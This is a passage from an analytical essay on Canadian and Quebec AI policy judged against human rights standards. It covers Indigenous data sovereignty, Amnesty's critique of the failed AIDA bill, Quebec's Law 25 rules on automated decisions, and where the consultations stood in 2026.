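The hunters have little to complain about as individuals. They gave informed consent, and the developer kept its word. Data protection law largely stops applying once nobody can identify the people in the data. A hunter who withdraws now removes one route out of forty, which barely changes the map. Discrimination law is also hard to apply, because the model would have produced the same result for any valley without phones. Yet the whole nation may lose the valley, including the elders, who never consented.

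If the nation had signed an agreement with the developer on OCAP terms, its council would own the combined map. The council could refuse to license the map to the mining company, or add the elders' knowledge before licensing it. Without an agreement, the nation would have to wait until the mine was proposed. Canadian constitutional law obliges the government to consult a First Nation before making a decision that may harm its rights, and under the Declaration the state should seek the nation's consent before approving such a project. These protections are real, but they come late, when the nation has to argue against a map made from its own members' data.

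Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, citing the researcher Yasodara Córdova, also warn that information governments put online can expose confidential knowledge about medicines or weaken a community's land claim. They add that open data policies direct attention to who can see a dataset and away from what it leaves out.

### What communities do with their own tools

Gentelet's research on community-run projects examines what happens when the people concerned build the tools. Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne's *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a tool for social justice* describes a two-stage study. From 2019 to 2021, the researchers searched the web in English and French for still-active projects that marginalised groups were running for themselves, using AI or other digital technology to pursue a social justice goal. They then interviewed about a dozen people involved in some of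 them. The projects came from every inhabited continent.

Some groups used technology to collect large numbers of testimonies and prove that an injustice was systematic, a practice the authors call data witnessing. Others used it to redraw maps that misrepresented a territory, or to track the spending and activities of people in power. In the 2021 paper, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne had noticed that First Peoples' projects differed from the rest in their concern with land. Some documented how people used a territory or gathered evidence of damage from logging, oil and mining.

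The authors observed that such projects had little hierarchy and that the communities trusted them more. The groups tried to prevent problems, whereas governments and companies tended to react to them. Some groups refused to work with certain institutions at all. The working paper with Zumstein turns these findings into advice for outsiders who build AI tools to improve access to justice. Gentelet and colleagues recommend a citizen steering committee with influence from design through monitoring. Developers should heed the committee even when it wants something different from what they had planned. The community should be able to withdraw from the project and to veto partners with a history of discriminating against it or criminalising it. Developers who want to offer the tool to another group should reassess how that group will take part.

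This goes well beyond ordinary citizen participation, and the veto over partners is probably the most useful part. A group that has suffered from police profiling may not speak freely on a committee that includes the police. But the evidence has limits that matter for policy. The researchers included only active projects, so they left out collapsed ones that might have shown when community control fails. The findings on trust come from project materials and a few interviews with people involved, with no comparison group.

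Most of the tools were also fairly simple. The brief lists mobile apps, mapping tools, data visualisation and platforms for sharing information, and advises communities to avoid large-scale initiatives. A steering committee can govern a local mapping app, but it has much less power over a commercial language model that a distant company trained on data from around the world, even if the committee's own tool runs on that model. Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne (2026), in *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment*, present the findings as exploratory. They say the projects allow people to challenge exclusion and assert data sovereignty, which is a reasonable claim about what the groups are doing but does not establish how often they succeed.

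### Are human rights too individualistic?

Smuha addresses critics who find human rights too Western and too individualistic. They argue that these rights grew out of a European political tradition centred on the separate individual, who needs protection from the state. Such rights fit badly where people think first of duties to kin or land. They also fail to cover what AI does to groups. A model sorts people by what they share with others, so it can harm a community, as in the example of the hunters, without wronging any one member in a way a court would recognise.

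Collective rights answer the charge of individualism fairly well. Human rights law has long recognised self-determination, and the Declaration adds many other rights of peoples. The charge of Western bias is harder to dismiss. Indigenous representatives spent more than twenty years helping to negotiate the Declaration, so it is not simply a European product. But a First Nation that relies on it usually has to persuade a state's court or legislature, in that state's legal language. The relational ethics that Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne describe includes obligations to animals and rivers, and much of it is lost when a claim is put into that language.

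Collective rights also help some groups more than others. Gentelet's studies place First Peoples alongside groups marginalised by race, gender, sexuality or poverty, which makes sense for research on how they use technology, but their legal positions differ. A First Nation has a recognised claim to govern itself and a government that can sign a data agreement. Black residents of Montreal have neither as a group, and it is unclear who could consent or refuse on their behalf. For them, the more realistic protections are still equality law, public audits and organisations that can bring a case for many people.

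A group's rights can conflict with those of its members, for example over privacy. Norway does not break down its official statistics by ethnicity or Indigenous status because of concerns about privacy and misuse. According to the Expert Mechanism, this means there are no general data for producing statistics on the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Some studies have recorded ethnicity or language, but the Sámi do not control those data. An individual Sámi may be glad that the state keeps no list, while a Sámi institution needs figures to show that its schools lack teachers. If the Sámi held the data, people might fear misuse less, but a member who distrusted the institution holding it would still object.

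Community control of data can also silence people inside the community. Suppose several women want to take part in a study of domestic violence, but the council refuses because it fears the results will feed a stereotype. Given the history, the council's fear is reasonable, but the women also have good reason to want to be heard. Kate Jones's warning against a new group right to privacy is strongest in such cases. A workable compromise might leave each woman free to tell her own story and give the council a say over combined data that identify the community. This would not settle every case, since a person's DNA, for instance, also contains information about relatives who may not want it studied.

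The Declaration allows limits on the rights it contains where these are necessary to respect the rights of others, but it does not specify whose rights should prevail. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a dispute between Cindy Dickson and her own government, the Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation in Yukon, whose constitution requires council members to live on its settlement land. Dickson lived hundreds of kilometres away in Whitehorse, where her son could get medical care. The majority accepted that the rule, on its face, infringed her right to equality, but upheld it because the Canadian Charter shields collective rights that protect Indigenous difference. A First Nation that refused to release its data could try the same defence against one of its members, but it would have to show that its control of the data protects that difference rather than only the council.

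## Canadian and Quebec AI policy judged by human rights standards

Canada has tried once to pass a general AI law. In June 2022 the federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as Part 3 of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session and all unfinished government bills. Quebec reformed its privacy legislation in 2021 with Law 25, and in 2023 it asked nearly 250 experts how the province should govern AI.

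Gentelet does not appear to have published a brief, interview or committee testimony on AIDA, Law 25 or the 2023 consultation. Her 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology comes closest, but it does not discuss AIDA's provisions. In October 2025 she signed the *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'Innovation numérique* (2025), an open letter that describes the government's consultation on AIDA as biased. The letter also states that its signatories do not agree on every point. The detailed human rights criticism of AIDA came from organisations, including Amnesty's francophone Canadian section, which Gentelet represents in Amnesty's technology collective.

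### What AIDA would have done

AIDA was risk-based regulation for the private sector. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *La Loi sur l'intelligence artificielle et les données (LIAD)*, its purposes were to set common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI systems, and to prohibit certain conduct. Most of the duties applied to "high-impact" systems, which the original bill left the government to define by regulation.

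A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records, and publish a plain-language description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused serious harm. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, or ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

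If a bank's model refused a woman a mortgage, the bank would have owed duties under AIDA to the minister but none to her. Part 1 of the same bill, on consumer privacy, would have let her ask the bank to explain an automated decision that could significantly affect her, and would have let people sue over some privacy violations. So the drafters knew how to give individuals a claim, but did not include one in the part on AI.

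### Amnesty's brief

On 1 March 2024, Amnesty's two Canadian sections sent the House of Commons industry committee a brief, *Étude sur le projet de loi C-27* (2024). It has no named author, and there is no evidence that Gentelet wrote it. Amnesty opposed the bill as it stood but wanted Parliament to improve it. It thought Canada could still have rules in force in 2025.

One of Amnesty's best objections was that the definition of harm should include collective harm. The definition covered only physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property and an individual's economic loss. If a First Nation lost the use of a valley because of a map made from its hunters' data, no single hunter might have a loss that met this definition.

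Amnesty also objected that the bill exempted federal institutions, including the military and the intelligence services. This is a serious gap because governments carry out several of the abuses Amnesty fears most, such as mass surveillance. Amnesty pointed to the federal police's use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool, and to experiments with AI in processing immigration applications.

The bill made the industry minister responsible for enforcement and allowed the minister to name an official as AI and data commissioner. Amnesty considered this a conflict of interest, because the minister's department exists to help the industry grow. It cited the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Canada, which had warned that combining the two jobs can make a regulator less effective and less trusted. Amnesty also objected that the bill didn't require anyone to assess a system's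 effect on fundamental rights, gave people harmed by a system no individual remedy, and was introduced without public consultation.

Some of the brief's legal claims are wrong. Amnesty read "person" in the bill as covering only organisations, not human beings, but the bill defined the word as one that *includes* trusts, partnerships and other entities, which adds to its ordinary meaning. In any case, "person" mostly identified who had to comply, and the bill defined harm by its effects on "individuals".

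Amnesty also wrongly described the penalties as purely administrative. Its example was someone who releases an AI system intending to defraud the public and cause serious economic loss, which the bill made a criminal offence. Companies could be fined up to $25 million or 5 per cent of their global revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could be imprisoned for up to five years less a day. The brief also goes too far in suggesting that the bill ignored discrimination, because the bill's duty to reduce biased output used the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act. A paragraph about work permits for migrant workers appears in the middle of the discussion of public consultation, apparently by mistake.

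These errors do not affect the main objections, because a prosecution punishes the offender and does not compensate the woman who was refused a mortgage. Amnesty made 16 recommendations in four groups:

- **Definitions and scope (1–4):** recognise privacy as a fundamental right, include collective harm, put clear criteria for "high-impact" in the Act itself, and cover federal institutions.
- **Preventing harm and protecting vulnerable people (5–10):** ban uses such as social scoring, predictive policing and AI-driven autonomous weapons; require a rights impact assessment and proof of compliance before release; protect people from lower-impact systems too; and make the criteria easy to update.
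- **Transparency (11–13):** publish operating manuals, register systems in a public database, and give affected people meaningful information about systems and decisions, including during real-world tests.
- **Accountability (14–16):** add penalties beyond administrative ones and allow individual claims, have Parliament review the law periodically, and create simple routes to a remedy.

The recommendations on federal institutions and on individual claims matter most, and others depend on them. For example, Amnesty wanted the list of high-impact uses to include migration and border control. Federal authorities do most of that work, so adding it to the list would have achieved little while they remained exempt.

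### The government's amendments and the First Nations' complaint

The minister of innovation, science and industry, François-Philippe Champagne, had already sent the committee proposed amendments in November 2023, presenting them as a response to comments from stakeholders and opposition members. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system, including systems for hiring, biometric identification and policing. They would also have set duties for general-purpose systems and given the commissioner more powers. A separate change would have recognised privacy as a fundamental right.

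Amnesty welcomed much of this but still found the list too short. It also pointed out that moving powers from the minister to a commissioner chosen by the minister did not make enforcement independent. The minister defended the exemption for federal institutions, but Amnesty was unconvinced. Federal departments already had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which includes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but the directive is only an internal government policy.

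The amendments could not fix how the government had prepared the bill. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs across Canada, told the committee that the process was flawed because Canada had not consulted First Nations "nation to nation". A First Nation that governs itself expects to discuss a law with the federal government as one government to another, before the text is settled. An invitation to submit comments alongside companies and charities does not meet that expectation.

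The Assembly had a strong political case but a weak legal one. In a 2018 case brought by the Mikisew Cree First Nation, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitutional duty to consult does not apply while ministers develop legislation. But in 2021 Canada committed to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for consultation on new laws. That commitment makes the lack of consultation on AIDA harder to excuse, even if no court would have struck AIDA down for it.

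In April 2024, 24 organisations and 34 individuals took up the complaint in the *Appel commun réclamant le renvoi de la Loi sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), which asked the minister to withdraw AIDA from the bill, consult properly and start again. The signatories included civil liberties groups, the conservative-leaning Macdonald-Laurier Institute and a firearms institute, so dissatisfaction with the process extended well beyond human rights campaigners. Amnesty's English-speaking section is on the list of signatories, but its francophone section and Gentelet are not. Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada's AI legislation* (2024) reported that the government had consulted mostly with industry and that critics also objected that the bill did not address Indigenous data sovereignty.

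The bill died nine months later, so the campaigners were rid of AIDA but did not get the better law they had asked for. Whether this helped human rights depends on what Parliament would otherwise have passed. I think an amended AIDA would have been better than nothing for people affected by private-sector systems, because it would have produced records and audits that claimants could use, but it would have done almost nothing for people affected by a federal department's systems.

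### Quebec's consultation and what came of it

In April 2023 the Quebec government mandated the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises it on innovation, to lead a "collective reflection" on governing AI. The Conseil organised the work around six themes: the governance framework, investment, the state's own use of AI, jobs, other effects on society, and Quebec's international role. It held workshops and discussion groups, and invited public contributions from anyone with expertise or a point of view. The call for contributions ran for 36 days, according to the Conseil's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023).

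The Conseil delivered its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024), in January and published it in February. The report calls for an AI law and makes 12 main recommendations and 25 complementary ones, according to the law firm BLG's *Ready for AI* (2024). It is unclear what role Obvia played as an organisation, or whether Gentelet took part.

Quebec has not passed the law the Conseil called for. The government's list of AI measures for the public administration, *Mesures clés 2024–2026*, instead reports a statement of principles, guides and tools, and a centre of expertise. These may well help officials use AI more carefully, but the statement of principles has the same weakness as the company codes that Gentelet and Mizrahi criticised.

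Quebec's process was still better than the federal one in an important respect, because the Conseil consulted people before anyone had drafted an AI bill. Participants could discuss whether to have a law and what it should cover, while critics of AIDA had to respond to an existing text. But the Conseil built the process mainly around experts, and 36 days is a short time for a small community group to form a view. Gentelet and Rurka, who interviewed about 15 civil society organisations involved in European AI consultations, recommend giving each organisation enough time to consult its members first.

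The provincial government also missed a chance to hear from more of the public when it cancelled an online consultation on digital identity and AI in government services. It had announced the consultation in October 2024, with discussion groups to follow. Gentelet was involved in a partial substitute, a 2025 study that Obvia carried out with the community organisation Communautique on how citizens would like to take part in such decisions. The study recommended permanent forums, several ways of participating, and discussion of real cases instead of hypothetical ones. These recommendations would be useful in a future consultation, but the government is not obliged to hold one.

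### Law 25 and automated decisions

Law 25, Quebec's strongest protection against automated decisions, predates the consultation. A witness before the C-27 committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, said the law combines new duties for organisations, new rights for citizens and new powers for the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. Its rules on automated decisions came into force in September 2023.

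These rules apply when a company or public body uses personal information to make a decision *exclusively* by automated means. The organisation must tell the person so, at the latest when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The person can have errors in that information corrected, and must be given a chance to present observations to an employee who can review the decision.

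Companies that ignore these duties risk large fines. If an organisation breaches the legislation intentionally or through gross fault and causes injury, a court must also award punitive damages of at least $1,000. People therefore have a legal right and can obtain a remedy, which AIDA did not offer. Law 25 covers provincial and municipal bodies as well as companies, whereas AIDA exempted the federal government.

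The word "exclusively" leaves a large gap, as Quebec's social assistance system shows. The Ministry of Employment and Social Solidarity recently introduced UNIR, software that digitises applicants' files and manages them centrally. An assigned official used to follow each file, but an algorithm now sets priorities and distributes tasks to available officials across the province.

*Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (Nantel, Poisson et al., 2026) describes how this has affected people on social assistance. They have to explain their situation again to each new official, which can be humiliating, and there have been reports of delays, errors and lost documents. The television programme *Enquête* investigated the system's failures in March 2026.

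Suppose UNIR sends an official a woman's file without her rent receipt, and the official reduces her benefit as a result. Because an official made the decision, the duties on exclusively automated decisions would probably not apply, even though the software caused the problem. She could contest the decision through the ordinary procedures, but Law 25 would not entitle her to know how UNIR had handled her file. The same limit would affect many systems that score or sort cases before a person makes the final decision.

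Law 25 also requires organisations to assess the privacy risks of certain projects, according to a government release. This is narrower than the rights assessment Amnesty wanted from Ottawa, because a system can protect everyone's data and still treat people unequally. The law also gives First Nations little control over anonymised data about their land.

Nantel and colleagues wrote their brief for Quebec's ombudsman in July 2026 on behalf of Obvia. Gentelet was one of its two scientific reviewers, and the suggested citation lists her among its four authors. This makes it better evidence of her views than the Amnesty brief, although it is still an institutional position. Nantel and colleagues count 258 algorithms in the government's public inventory, including some meant to help prevent pupils from dropping out and others that flag tax files for review. They report a 2025 survey in which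 nearly 45 per cent of respondents opposed the Quebec government using AI.

The brief recommends real offline alternatives, independent security and privacy audits, and clear ways to identify, contest and correct algorithmic errors. It also calls on public bodies to adapt their data practices to First Peoples' right of self-determination and First Peoples' own data principles. But it does not specify who would hear a challenge from the woman with the missing receipt or whether the ministry would have to follow the decision, and the ombudsman can only make recommendations. The brief also relies on the Montréal Declaration for responsible AI, a voluntary set of ethics principles, which suggests that Gentelet's colleagues find such texts more useful than she did in her 2021 article.

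### Where matters stand in December 2026

Canada still has no general AI law. In October 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, held a 30-day consultation, which his government called a "national sprint", on a national AI strategy. More than 160 organisations and individuals, including Gentelet and both of Amnesty's Canadian sections, signed the open letter refusing to take part. They wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026, a task force that better represented the people AI harms, and a less slanted survey.

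Obvia took part in the consultation, and *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025) sets out its submission. Gentelet directs the network's work with civil society, but she joined a boycott of the consultation. Both choices are defensible, since a submission might improve the strategy, while a refusal denies the government the chance to claim civil society's approval.

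The Gouvernement du Canada (2026) says that more than 11,300 people responded to the public consultation, the industry department's largest ever, and that task force members delivered 32 reports. These figures are evidence against the charge that few people were interested, but they do not show that the people most affected had a fair hearing. According to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), the survey prioritized economic benefits and the government used AI to assess the responses.

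The critics opened their own People's Consultation on AI in January 2026. In a launch statement, Gentelet said she hoped it would show that social innovation in AI is compatible with inclusion and social justice, and called the inclusion of citizens and civil society "essential". She did not mention enforceable rights, although others quoted in the same release demanded strong laws and independent audits. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent the results to the government on 30 March. Some of the submissions came from group discussions, so more than 65 people contributed, but the consultation clearly reached far fewer people than the government's.

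The government launched its strategy later in 2026 under the slogan "AI for all". Within a week it introduced a bill on safer social media, aimed largely at protecting children. The bill may address some of the harms the open letter describes, but it is no substitute for a law on automated decisions about jobs, loans or benefits.

Parliament has continued to study the subject. The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Evidence* (2026) records hearings on how AI affects human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups, and on the right to work. On 4 May 2026 the committee considered a draft report in private, but the public notice does not identify its subject. It is unclear whether the committee has published a final report on AI. A report could put pressure on the government but could not bind it.

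An international commitment may eventually do more. On 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit that Gentelet attended, Canada signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its treaty is open to countries outside Europe. States that ratify the treaty must make effective remedies available for human rights violations resulting from AI, assess risks to human rights, and seek public discussion of important questions about the technology.

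The convention applies mainly to public authorities, which AIDA left out. For companies, each state may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. Canada does not appear to have ratified it, and its signature alone does not oblige it to provide any of those remedies. Even after ratification, Parliament and the provinces would have to write most of the protections into their own laws before someone who was refused a benefit could rely on them.
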